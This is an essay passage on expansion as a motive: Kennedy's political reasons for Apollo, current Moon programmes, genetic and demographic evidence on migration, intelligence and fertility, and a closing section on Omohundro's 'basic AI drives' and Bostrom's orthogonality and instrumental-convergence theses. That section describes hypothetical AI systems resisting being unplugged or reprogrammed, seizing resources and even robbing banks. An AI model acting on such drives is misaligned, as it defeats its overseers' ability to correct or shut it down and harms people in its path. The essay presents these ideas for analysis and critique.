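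In *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961), Johnson recommended a Moon landing as the first dramatic project that America could win. He warned that other countries would side with whichever power looked like the future leader, according to Arnold. Johnson also saw the space programme partly as a continuation of the public works of the 1930s, according to The Space Review's *Apollo and America's Cold War (part 1)*. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was planning to cut military spending and wanted other work for the aerospace companies, Garber writes.

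On 25 May 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon "before this decade is out". Americans then had fifteen minutes' experience of human spaceflight. His *Special Message to the Congress on Urgent National Needs* (1961) presents the request as part of a battle "between freedom and tyranny" to win over people choosing between the two systems. He added later in the speech, in a passage reprinted in Universe Today's *I believe this nation should commit itself*, that "this is not merely a race" and that American eagerness didn't depend on what others did.

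The next year Kennedy told a crowd at Rice University in Texas that America had chosen to go to the Moon because it was hard. Given von Braun's ranking, this was almost literally true, since an easier goal would have favoured the Soviets.

### "I'm not that interested in space"

On 21 November 1962 Kennedy met NASA's administrator, James Webb, and other officials to discuss whether the Moon programme, Apollo, needed about $400 million more that year. Kennedy secretly recorded the meeting, and the public first heard the tape in 2001. In the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Kennedy asks Webb whether Apollo is NASA's top priority. Webb says it is only one of several. He wants to protect the scientific programmes, partly because nobody yet knows what the Moon's surface is like or whether people can live in weightlessness.

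Kennedy disagrees. He says weather satellites and the rest are desirable but can wait, because the Moon is "in a sense a race" and coming second would be like coming second at anything. He compares the seven billion dollars for space with the seven million the government is spending on desalinating water. Webb suggests aiming for general "preeminence in space". Kennedy replies that the government has been claiming this for five years and nobody believes it, because the Soviets have the bigger rocket. He mentions a particle accelerator at Stanford, supposedly the best in the world, and complains that nobody knows anything about it.

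Kennedy says that if the Moon isn't the priority, the government shouldn't be spending this kind of money, "because I'm not that interested in space". He is willing to spend reasonable amounts to learn about space, but he thinks only the hope of beating the Soviets, after starting behind them, justifies spending so much so quickly.

Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* argues that Kennedy's famous remark was mainly about the results of space science, not the whole space programme. This is a fair correction, since he was arguing for more emphasis on the Moon when he made it. But it doesn't affect the evidence for his motive, which he states separately in the same speech. NASA's *Background and Analysis* treats the meeting where he spoke as the bluntest evidence of why he backed Apollo, and calls his backing a political decision to achieve a political goal.

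The race was also rather one-sided at this stage, but Kennedy needed only to believe there was a rival. NASA notes that in late 1962 the Soviets had not yet committed to a landing and didn't believe the Americans were serious. They committed to one in 1964, but their Moon rocket failed in all four test flights.

### Was Kennedy a visionary?

Space enthusiasts often tell the story differently. Garber reports that the historian Lawrence Suid credits Kennedy with an innate sense of adventure and a romantic interest in space. Suid draws on people who knew Kennedy well, including his brother Robert and his adviser Ted Sorensen. In this view, Kennedy saw himself as a successor to Columbus, and the Soviet challenge gave him an opportunity to do what he already wanted.

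Garber finds no solid evidence for this. Before the 1960 election, both Kennedy brothers told the engineer Charles Stark Draper over dinner that rockets were a waste of money. A journalist who covered the White House thought Kennedy knew less about space than about almost any other major issue. Suid argues that Kennedy had decided by 14 April, before the Bay of Pigs, and cites Sorensen telling a reporter that evening that they were going to the Moon. But Kennedy didn't ask Johnson which contest to enter until six days later. The friends' testimony is also weak, because they were describing a murdered president whom they admired.

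A better argument for the enthusiasts is that Kennedy repeatedly proposed going to the Moon with the Soviets, which he would hardly have done if he had only wanted to beat them. He had his brother sound out a Soviet intelligence officer in May 1961, raised the idea with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna ten days after his speech to Congress, and proposed it again at the United Nations in September 1963. But Garber sees cooperation as another way to make the same political gains at a lower cost, and NASA suggests that Kennedy was looking for a way out of his commitment.

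Kennedy's private doubts support that reading. In a September 1963 conversation with Webb, released by the JFK Library (2011), he asked why they should spend so much to put a man on the Moon and said that without a military use it would look like a stunt. The Space Review's *Analyzing the new Kennedy tape* (2011) cautions that this was perhaps the lowest point of his enthusiasm. He also said that people might be glad of the journey once it was over. He may have come to like the idea somewhat, but he wouldn't have paid for it without Soviet competition, since he had the chance to fund it in March 1961 and didn't.

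Other people did want to go to the Moon for its own sake. Von Braun had dreamed of space travel since boyhood, and NASA's planners had made a landing their long-term goal in 1959. But they couldn't have paid for it themselves. Von Braun spent most of his early career building missiles, first for Nazi Germany, which used concentration camp prisoners to make them, and then for the American army. Like the boat to the island, Apollo depended on different people for different things, with enthusiasts planning it and a president who was not very interested in space supplying the money.

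### What Apollo cost and why it ended

In November 1962 the budget office expected Apollo to cost $16.4 billion through 1967, according to NASA. The programme had cost about $25 billion by the time it ended, or more than $250 billion in 2020 prices. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4 per cent in 1966, compared with less than 0.5 per cent in recent years. NASA considers only the Panama Canal and the Manhattan Project comparable in scale.

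Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon on 20 July 1969. Eleven more men followed him, the last two in December 1972. NASA had planned three further landings but cancelled them in 1970, and parts of its unused Moon rockets became museum exhibits. By 1969, NASA's share of the federal budget had fallen to little more than half its peak. The historian Roger Launius examined opinion polls from the 1960s and found that fewer than half of Americans thought Apollo was worth its cost, except around the time of Armstrong's landing.

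Apollo required the ability to reach the Moon, but as with the Ming fleet, the voyages ended while the state could still have continued them. Engineers knew more about reaching the Moon in 1973 than in 1961, but America had already won the contest Kennedy had asked for, and the Vietnam War and domestic programmes competed for the money.

### Back to the Moon

Nobody has landed on the Moon since 1972, but two governments are now trying to land people there. Four astronauts flew around it on NASA's Artemis II mission in April 2026. According to Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026), NASA plans to practise docking with landers in Earth orbit in the summer of 2027 and to land a crew with Artemis IV in 2028, though outside experts doubt that date. SpaceX and Blue Origin are building landers. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports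 that NASA will choose between them only when tests show an obvious choice.

China intends to land two astronauts on the Moon before 2030. Global Times' *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030* (2026) describes a plan to launch the lander and a crew of three separately and have them meet in orbit around the Moon. The spacecraft and lander will first fly without people, according to David's *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030* (2026). City News Service's *China plans 2-astronaut lunar landing before 2030* (2026) stresses that the timetable is still only a target.

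Rivalry is again one of the main reasons for returning to the Moon. An American presidential order of December 2025 calls for a landing by 2028 to assert leadership in space, develop a lunar economy and prepare for Mars. *NASA Shares Plans to Accelerate Artemis, Return to Moon* (Deal, 2026) covers a November 2026 update by NASA's leaders on their efforts to speed up the programme. They speak openly of competing with China. Chinese officials deny that they are in a race and talk instead about science, peaceful cooperation and the old dream of making China a space power, which is also a matter of prestige.

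Both countries hope to build a base near the Moon's south pole, where craters that never get sunlight contain ice. A base could supply water and perhaps fuel, so the current programmes have a practical aim that Apollo lacked. But robots could be used to study the ice, and nobody has yet shown that a business on the Moon could pay for itself. The ice has also been there for a very long time, so its value doesn't easily explain the dates of 2028 and 2030.

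The owners of the two American companies come closest to wanting expansion for its own sake. Elon Musk founded SpaceX to help people settle Mars, as insurance against a disaster on Earth, and in early 2026 he said the company would first focus on a city on the Moon. Jeff Bezos, who owns Blue Origin, wants millions of people to live and work in space and heavy industry to move off the Earth. Both men may well be sincere, but their companies also have NASA contracts worth billions of dollars for their landers, and the timing of the next Moon landing depends mostly on governments, as it did in the 1960s.

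### A gene for exploring?

Supporters of space travel often say that people explore because it is in their nature, or even in their DNA. They usually mean the gene *DRD4*, which carries the instructions for one of the brain's receptors for dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation. One stretch of the gene repeats, most often four times. In the 1990s, some researchers reported that people with longer versions, especially the one with seven repeats, were more inclined to seek new experiences.

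In 1999 Chuansheng Chen and three colleagues combined existing data on 2,320 people from 39 populations. They found a correlation of 0.85 between the proportion of long versions of the gene in each population and how far its ancestors had migrated in roughly the previous 30,000 years. This is very high for a single gene and a complicated history. The seven-repeat version is especially common among Indigenous people in South America, whose ancestors migrated the farthest.

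Chance could produce much of this pattern. Suppose 20 per cent of the copies of the gene in a population have seven repeats, and ten people leave to found another population. They carry twenty copies, so there is about a 9 per cent chance that at least seven of those copies, or 35 per cent, have seven repeats. Their descendants could inherit that higher proportion even if none of the founders had any special wish to travel. A long migration involves many such departures, and the peoples at the end of it are closely related, so they don't count as independent cases.

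Luke Matthews and Paul Butler tried to address this problem in 2011 by using other parts of the genome to estimate how closely 18 Indigenous populations were related. They still found a link between migration distance and the versions with seven and two repeats. This makes chance a less convincing explanation, but 18 populations is a small sample, and several of them migrated along much of the same route.

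Even if the link is real, a taste for exploring may not explain it. The variants could have become common after people arrived, because they helped in the new surroundings. Among the Ariaal of northern Kenya, men with the seven-repeat version were better nourished than others if they lived as nomads, but not if they were settled. This was one small study, but it shows how nomadic life could favour the variant even if the variant didn't cause anyone to leave. The link with personality is also doubtful, since a 2008 review that combined many studies found no reliable connection between the number of repeats and novelty seeking. And the seven-repeat version is rare in East Asia, although people travelled a long way to get there.

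Any claim that the whole species shares an urge to expand must also account for how few people move far. In 2024, about 304 million people, or 3.7 per cent of the world's population, lived outside the country of their birth. Border controls stop some others from moving abroad, and many more people move within their own countries, but wars and wages explain much of this movement too.

In the late nineteenth century, the United States had few restrictions on European immigration, and large numbers of Norwegians moved there. The economic historians Ran Abramitzky, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson studied who left, using records of about 50,000 Norwegian men. Men were less likely to emigrate if their parents owned property, or if their place in the family gave them a better chance of inheriting it. An urge to explore doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it is hard to see why men who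 expected to inherit the farm would have felt it less.

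## Do more intelligent populations grow faster?

A population can't keep expanding unless births outnumber deaths, so if intelligence drives expansion, we might expect more intelligent populations to grow faster. Whether they do depends on the comparison. Animal species with large brains usually reproduce slowly. The human population grew faster and faster for thousands of years as people learned more, but its growth has slowed sharply since the 1960s, while people were getting more schooling than ever.

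### The cost of a large brain

A chimpanzee mother raises each infant with little help, and usually waits five or six years before having the next. One reason is that a large brain takes a lot of energy to grow and maintain. The primatologists Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik argue that every species therefore has a "grey ceiling", a brain size above which mothers would have so few young that the population might die out. The ceiling is generally higher for birds than for mammals, because many male birds help to feed the chicks.

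Humans can reproduce faster than chimpanzees, although on this reasoning they should reproduce even more slowly. Richerson and Boyd report in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* that the shortest interval between human births is nearly half that of other apes. Adult hunter-gatherers also die at lower rates than adult chimpanzees.

The shorter interval between births makes a large difference. Suppose a mother can have children for 24 years and half her children die before they grow up. If she gives birth every six years, she has four children and two survive, just enough to replace their parents. If she gives birth every three and a half years, she has about seven, and three or four survive.

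Human mothers can have children this often because other people help to feed and look after them. Anthropologists disagree about who helped most. Kristen Hawkes and her colleagues emphasise grandmothers, such as those of the Hadza in Tanzania, who dig up starchy roots, and have suggested that men hunt big game to show off. But among the Ache and the Hiwi of South America, grandmothers produce little spare food compared with men. Two other anthropologists asked Ache hunters which of two imaginary bands they would join. Most single men chose the band where they would be the best hunter, while fathers overwhelmingly chose the one with other good hunters, where their families would eat better.

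Large brains contributed to this arrangement, since people need them to learn how to hunt and to follow rules about marriage and kinship. But an ape born with a larger brain and no extra helpers would probably have had fewer young.

### How a better plough becomes more people

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until food runs short. Economists describe most of history before about 1800 as a Malthusian regime. When people invented something useful, they became richer for a while and raised more children. The extra people shared the same land, so incomes fell back to roughly where they had started.

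Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, set this out in a simple model. Each adult earns an income y and spends a fraction γ of it on children, who cost ρ each to raise. The number of surviving children per adult is therefore

n = γy/ρ

The model gives each child one parent, so the population is steady when n is 1. That happens when income is ρ/γ, which doesn't depend on technology. Suppose people spend 30 per cent of their income on children, and a child costs 30 sacks of grain to raise. Income then settles at 100 sacks. If a better plough raises income to 110 sacks, n is 1.1 and the next generation is 10 per cent larger. Each worker then has less land, and the population keeps growing until income is back to 100 sacks, so the long-run effect of the plough is a larger population with the same income per person.

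Ashraf and Galor tested whether better technology led to denser populations or higher incomes by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They estimated a country's technology from how long its people had been farming, because early farmers had more time to develop writing, metalwork and transport. In 1500, a country with a 1 per cent longer history of farming had about 1.3 per cent more people per square kilometre, but its income per person was only 0.16 per cent higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because something else might have made some regions both early to farm and crowded later, they also used the number of local wild species suitable for domestication to predict when farming began. The link with population density remained.

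The evidence on income is weaker than the evidence on density. It covers only 31 countries in 1500, and the margin of error allows an effect of up to about 0.4 per cent. Most of the population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane calls the atlas's figures for most countries before 1500 "little more than guesses" in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*. But the general conclusion doesn't depend on the atlas alone, since the skeletons of early farmers also suggest that farming supported more people without making them better off.

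### More people, more ideas

In the Malthusian regime, technology determines how many people can live. The economist Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, added an effect in the other direction, because a larger population contains more people who might invent something. His model starts with an equation for output:

Y = A p^α T^(1−α)

Y is total output, A is the level of technology, p is the population and T is the amount of land. α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much output rises when more people work the same land. Kremer sets T to 1 because the amount of land doesn't change. Output per person is then Ap^(α−1), which falls as the population grows.

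The population grows until output per person is down to a fixed level, ȳ, at which births equal deaths. The population at that point is

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two-thirds, the exponent is 3, so doubling the level of technology eventually lets eight times as many people live on the same land.

Kremer then assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. An invention costs no more to make if a million people use it than if ten do, so the whole population benefits from each one. The growth rate of technology is therefore

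(dA/dt)/A = gp

where g is the average contribution of one person. Because the population depends on technology, its growth rate is 1/(1−α) times the growth rate of technology:

(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1−α)

In this equation, the percentage growth rate doubles when the population doubles. A population of 100 million growing by 0.05 per cent a year will grow by 0.1 per cent a year once it reaches 200 million. In exponential growth, like that of bacteria with plenty of food, the percentage would stay the same.

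Kremer compared this rule with estimates of world population going back a million years. He found that annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. The table compares this rule with the growth that followed each date. The last row uses United Nations (UN) data from DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025), for the year to October 2025.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth by Kremer's rule (per cent a year) | Estimated growth (per cent a year) |
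|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58 | 2.02 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33 | 1.81 |
| 2025 | 8,250 | 4.32 | 0.8 |

The rule works surprisingly well until the 1960s and then fails badly. Kremer also relied on McEvedy and Jones for most of the figures before 1920. He got similar results from three other sets of estimates, though these were also made without early censuses. There is little doubt that growth accelerated. By Kremer's figures, it averaged less than 0.001 per cent a year before farming, about 0.04 per cent from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and about 0.07 per cent from then until 1600.

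The model holds g constant, so growth can speed up without people becoming more intelligent. It speeds up because there are more people to invent things and because they keep what earlier people invented. Greater intelligence could be included as a higher g, and doubling g would speed up growth as much as doubling the population. Writing, schools and better institutions probably did raise g at various times. But if a constant g fits the data about as well as anyone could expect, the acceleration is not evidence that people were becoming more intelligent.

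### Lands cut off by the sea

Kremer also looked at regions whose people couldn't share inventions with one another. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World (Africa, Asia and Europe) and from one another. If all these regions started with similar technology and population densities, the largest had the most potential inventors. Kremer's model so predicts that the largest region would advance fastest and become the most densely populated.

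| Region | Land (million km²) | People about 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Kremer ranks the regions' technology in the same order as their land area. If technology were unrelated to starting population size, the chance of the two orders matching would be 1 in 24. On the still smaller Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut it off.

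But there are only a few cases, and Kremer's explanation is not the only one that fits them. Diamond argues that Eurasia had the best animals and crops for farming, which would also put the Old World first. Tasmania ranks below mainland Australia because its people had fewer kinds of tools, but researchers disagree about whether its small population explains the difference in tools. Kremer's model also underestimates population density in the Americas. When he chose g to match the density of the Old World, the model predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre there, less than a sixth of the estimate. Neither Kremer's explanation nor Diamond's requires people in one region to have been more intelligent than people in another.

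### When births fell

In the late eighteenth century, Sweden had about 33 births and 27 deaths a year for every thousand people. Deaths fell first, as food supplies improved and fewer people caught smallpox. Births stayed high until the late nineteenth century, so the population grew quickly even though many Swedes emigrated. By the 1930s there were about 14 births and 12 deaths per thousand, and growth was slow again. This shift from high death and birth rates to low ones is called the demographic transition, and almost every country has been through at least part of it.

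Kremer's fuller model allows for the transition. Populations take time to grow, so once technology improves fast enough, people become richer before population growth can use up the gain. Kremer assumes, based on economic theory and a survey of earlier research, that populations grow faster as people escape poverty but more slowly once people are well off. Income keeps rising, so population growth eventually slows. The model shows how the change could happen, but it doesn't explain why richer people want fewer children.

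Women's schooling is a large part of the usual explanation. A woman who stays at school tends to marry later, can earn more outside the home, and may know more about contraception. Educated parents also often prefer to have fewer children and spend more on each. In western Kenya, Kremer and fellow economists Esther Duflo and Pascaline Dupas gave free uniforms to pupils in randomly chosen schools, which made it cheaper to stay. Fewer girls dropped out, and the share who became pregnant within three years fell from about 16 to 13 per cent. This is good evidence that schooling can delay births, but a delay needn't mean fewer children. When Norway made pupils stay at school longer in the 1960s, women had their first child later but about as many children overall.

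Schooling is not always necessary for births to fall, either. French couples began having fewer children in the late eighteenth century, when most French women couldn't sign their names. Today, births are also falling in countries that are far from rich, such as Mexico, where income per person is about 28 per cent of the American level. Mexican women now have about 1.51 children each, fewer than the 1.57 for non-Hispanic white women in the United States, according to *Рождаемость в мире впервые опустилась ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, a Russian news report by pln-pskov.ru on a 2026 study.

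Women worldwide had about four children each in the mid-1970s and now have about 2.2, according to *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX. The replacement level, at which each generation just replaces the last, is about 2.1 where few children die and slightly higher for the world as a whole. Population Reference Bureau figures reported in Baq.kz's *Әлем қартайып бара ма?* show that more than 70 per cent of people live in countries or areas at or below replacement. The world's population is still growing mainly because so many people born when families were larger are now having children.

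In 2024, the UN projected that the world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall slightly (Global Issues, *Growing or shrinking?*, 2024). It put the chance of a peak this century at 80 per cent, up from 30 per cent a decade earlier (ThePrint, *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*).

The peak may come sooner. China already has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected in 2024, according to *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that world fertility probably fell below replacement in 2026, for the first time in history, and that the population will peak at about nine billion in 2056, the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 reports in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026). Their forecast assumes that current trends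 continue, so a recovery in births or a further fall would change it.

In 1960 three engineers extended a rule like Kremer's into the future and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, though Kremer presumes they were joking.

### Higher scores, smaller families

IQ scores rose during the twentieth century while birth rates fell in most of the same countries, the opposite of what we would expect if higher scores made populations grow faster. But these trends don't show that intelligence reduces births. A 2018 analysis by the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, which combined studies of more than 600,000 people, found that an extra year of schooling raises a person's score by roughly one to five points. More schooling could therefore both raise scores and reduce births, even if neither affected the other. The rise in scores may also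 partly reflect familiarity with the kind of puzzles in the tests, rather than a better ability to solve new problems.

Before anyone knew that intelligence test scores were rising, some psychologists predicted that they would fall. They had noticed that schoolchildren with many brothers and sisters got lower scores on average, and concluded that less intelligent parents were having more children. In 1932 researchers gave an intelligence test to almost every eleven-year-old in Scotland, about 87,000 children, and in 1947 they gave the same test to about 71,000 more. The average score rose from 34.5 to 36.7 out of 76.

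One problem with the prediction was that surveys of schoolchildren miss adults who had no children. In 1962 the geneticists James Higgins, Elizabeth Reed and Sheldon Reed included childless adults in a study of families in Minnesota. Because people with the lowest scores often had no children, including them largely removed the negative link between scores and family size.

### Counting the children of men and women

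Later studies avoided this problem by testing people when they were young and counting their children decades later. Many still found that people with higher scores had fewer children in the United States and Britain, especially among women. In Sweden, the largest study found that men with higher scores had more children.

| Study | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Retherford and William Sewell (1988) | From a sample of about 10,000 people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957 | Higher scorers had fewer children, especially women |
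| Gerhard Meisenberg (2010) | Several thousand Americans tested in 1980, with children counted in 2004 | Correlations from −0.24 to −0.03 in four groups by race and sex |
| Satoshi Kanazawa (2014) | People born in Britain in one week of March 1958 | Fifteen more IQ points reduced a woman's odds of having any children by 21–25 per cent, but made no clear difference for men |
| Martin Kolk and Kieron Barclay (2019) | Hundreds of thousands of Swedish men born from 1951 to 1967, tested for military service | Higher scorers had more children |

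The American correlations are small. Even the strongest, −0.24, accounts for less than 6 per cent of the variation in the number of children. The Wisconsin sample also leaves out people who never finished high school. This could matter a great deal, because in Sweden the men with the lowest scores had the fewest children.

Kolk and Barclay also compared brothers, who grew up in the same family. Men in the lowest-scoring group had 0.56 fewer children than brothers with an IQ of about 100, and men in the highest-scoring group had 0.09 more. Most of the association therefore comes from men with very low scores having few children. The study had no scores for women, because Sweden didn't conscript them.

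In a later study, Kolk and Barclay found that marriage accounted for much of the association and income for part of it. Men with higher scores tended to earn more and were more likely to marry. A man's income may make him more attractive as a husband, while a woman with a good career has often had to give up more to have a child. Higher intelligence could therefore go with larger families for men and smaller ones for women.

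These effects also depend on the society. Marika Jalovaara and colleagues found that in four Nordic countries, women with more schooling used to have fewer children than other women, but that the gap has disappeared in all of them except Finland. Public childcare and parental leave may have helped close the gap by making it easier to combine work with children, though the study doesn't prove this.

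Adjusting for schooling doesn't completely solve the problem. If intelligent people stay at school longer and therefore have fewer children, adjusting for schooling hides part of intelligence's effect on births. If schooling itself raises test scores and delays births, failing to adjust for it exaggerates that effect. Both probably happen. In Kanazawa's data, the association for women remained after he adjusted for education and earnings, so schooling may not be the whole explanation there. But the correlation differs among these societies, and the Swedish result rules out a general law that intelligence reduces the number of children.

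### Genes that predict schooling

Geneticists have looked for the same pattern in DNA. They take many small genetic variants that are slightly more common in people with more schooling, weight each one, and add them up to get a polygenic score.

Augustine Kong and colleagues at the Icelandic company deCODE calculated such scores for about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later. This effect was stronger for women, and it remained among people with the same amount of schooling. The average score therefore fell slowly over generations. The team estimated that this might reduce average IQ by about 0.04 points a decade, or perhaps 0.3 if the scores included all the relevant variants. Even the larger figure is only a tenth of the rate at which measured IQ rose during much of the twentieth century.

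David Hugh-Jones and Abdel Abdellaoui found a similar pattern among about 410,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Genetic scores that predict more education, higher earnings and better health also predicted fewer children, mainly among people with lower incomes and less education. Only about one in twenty people invited to UK Biobank joined, and those who did are healthier and better educated than the average Briton, which could distort the estimated size of the effect.

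The scores predict schooling, which differs from intelligence, and they also pick up effects of patience, health and family background. In 2018 Kong's team examined variants that parents carried but hadn't passed on to their children. These variants still predicted the children's schooling, about 30 per cent as strongly as the inherited ones, presumably because they affected how the parents lived and raised their children. A lower average score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a less intelligent population.

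In Norwegian military records, average IQ scores rose among men born up to about 1975 and then began to fall. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg examined more than 700,000 men and found both the rise and the fall among brothers in the same families. Differences in how many children each kind of family has can't explain changes between brothers, so the main cause must have been something in the men's surroundings, such as schooling or how they spent their time.

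### Scores for people who never went to school

Researchers can also calculate polygenic scores for people who died thousands of years ago. In a 2024 preprint, Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues analysed DNA from more than 8,000 ancient people in Europe and western Asia. They reported that selection had changed how common many genetic variants were over the past 14,000 years, including some that are now associated with more schooling and higher scores on cognitive tests. This does not establish that farming or cities made people more intelligent, or that more intelligent people had more surviving children.

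That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Hardly any of these ancient people went to school, so nobody can check whether the score predicted anything about how they thought. A variant that keeps teenagers in school today might have spread because it helped their ancestors fight infection or store fat. Ancient DNA also comes only from bones that survived, and many parts of the world have provided few samples.

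A similar claim about height shows how scores can mislead. Several studies reported that selection had made northern Europeans taller than southern Europeans. In 2019 two teams repeated the analysis with UK Biobank data, and most of the evidence disappeared because the earlier scores had partly confused the effects of genes with other differences between the populations. Researchers now have better ways to address this problem, including comparisons within families. But schooling depends even more than height on where and how people grow up, so claims about its history need stronger evidence.

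### Why "national IQ" can't answer the question

Some researchers have compared each country's average IQ with its population growth, using a dataset that the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen published in 2002 and Lynn later revised. The dataset gives an average IQ for almost every country, but many of the figures are worthless.

The first version listed 185 countries, but Lynn and Vanhanen had test results for only 81 and guessed the other 104 from the scores of nearby or similar countries. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from a few dozen children in a home in Spain for children with developmental disabilities. In later versions, the figure for Angola came from 19 people and the one for Eritrea from children in orphanages. The demographer Rebecca Sear, who reviewed the data, concluded that they don't provide accurate or comparable measures of cognitive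 ability.

The errors don't simply cancel out. The psychologist Jelte Wicherts and two colleagues reviewed the tests from sub-Saharan Africa and found that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out many samples with higher scores. Lynn and Vanhanen put the region's average below 70, while Wicherts' team got about 80 from a wider set of studies. Even the higher figure is not a reliable measure of intelligence, because the same test can measure different things in different places. A child who has never used a pencil or seen a multiple-choice question may do badly on a puzzle that she could solve in another form. In 2020, after criticism of the data, the psychologist Cory Clark and her colleagues retracted a paper in *Psychological Science* that had used national IQ figures.

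Better sampling alone would not fix the comparison. Countries with high birth rates tend to have less schooling, more childhood disease and poorer food, all of which can lower test scores. A negative correlation between test scores and birth rates would therefore be unsurprising even if intelligence affected neither births nor deaths.

Countries also use one another's inventions. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had far fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but could use inventions from all over the world. Many countries' populations grew fastest in the twentieth century after they got vaccines and antibiotics invented elsewhere, so this growth is weak evidence of how well their own people solve new problems.

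## Would an intelligent agent want to expand?

Expansion can be a final goal, which an agent wants for its own sake, as a king might want a larger kingdom simply because it is larger. It can also be an instrumental goal, which an agent wants because it helps achieve something else. Kennedy, for example, wanted to reach the Moon in order to beat the Soviets. Or expansion can be a side effect, as when farming spread across Europe through people who only wanted fields for their children. A population's birth rate therefore doesn't show whether anyone in it wants it to grow.

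The difference matters most when expansion stops being useful. The king would keep expanding. But America stopped sending people to the Moon once it had won the race, and the farmers' children might have stayed at home if the old fields had fed them all.

The best-known argument that intelligent agents would want to expand is about instrumental goals. People who worry about AI developed it, but it covers any agent that makes plans, so it should apply to humans too.

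### A chess robot that robs banks

According to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives" unless their designers explicitly counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, Omohundro gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. His argument has roughly five steps:

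1. An intelligent system has a goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it.
2. It improves itself, and ends up behaving like the rational agent of economics, which weighs outcomes by how likely and how desirable they are.
3. It protects itself and its goal, because a robot that somebody unplugs or reprograms plays less chess.
4. Space, time, matter and energy are useful for almost any goal.
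5. So it tries to get more of them, and has no built-in concern for anyone it hurts in the process.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) extends this to exploration. An agent that gets resources early can use them for longer and keep others from taking them. Most resources are in space, so it has a reason to get there first. The same drive for resources might lead the chess robot to rob banks to pay for chess tutors.

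The second step is doubtful. Omohundro supports it with the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, and a rival could profit from the inconsistency, so an intelligent system would want to remove it. But an agent that never meets such a rival loses little by being slightly inconsistent. The last step depends on what else the agent wants. The chess robot is dangerous because its goal gives it no reason to avoid theft or murder, and Omohundro himself recommends giving machines cooperative goals.

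### Counting grains of sand

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) divides the argument into two theses. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A machine far more intelligent than any person might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is equally useful for counting sand and for curing diseases.

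The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Many people would call this irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning around this preference. Bostrom allows a few exceptions to his thesis. For example, a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

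One objection is that a mind better than ours at everything would also be better at ethics, and so have better goals. Bostrom replies that an agent could be excellent at getting what it wants and still lack whatever else it needs to understand morality fully. His thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so some goals may still be much more likely than others in machines that people build or in animals that evolved.

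If the orthogonality thesis is right, intelligence alone doesn't give an agent the final goal of expanding or of not expanding. Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because we wouldn't say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, although most have good reason to.

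Bostrom argues that a machine without rivals would still have reason to gather more than a modest amount of resources, even if it lacked the desire for status or friends that often leads people to gather more than they need. With advanced technology, it could turn almost any matter and energy into computers, defences or new lives. It could also build spacecraft that copy themselves, so one successful launch might eventually settle much of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to defend it. Bostrom therefore expects many kinds of superintelligent agent to spread outwards in all directions until the expansion of the universe puts the remaining matter out of reach.

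This forecast assumes that expansion takes few resources and that the agent has no serious rivals. Bostrom accepts that expansion may take too many resources for agents without the right technology, and that latecomers may find everything taken. The people on the coast meet neither condition, since boats take a lot of resources to build and the island may already have owners. A single machine might not meet them either, if Grace is right that technology comes from societies rather than individual minds.

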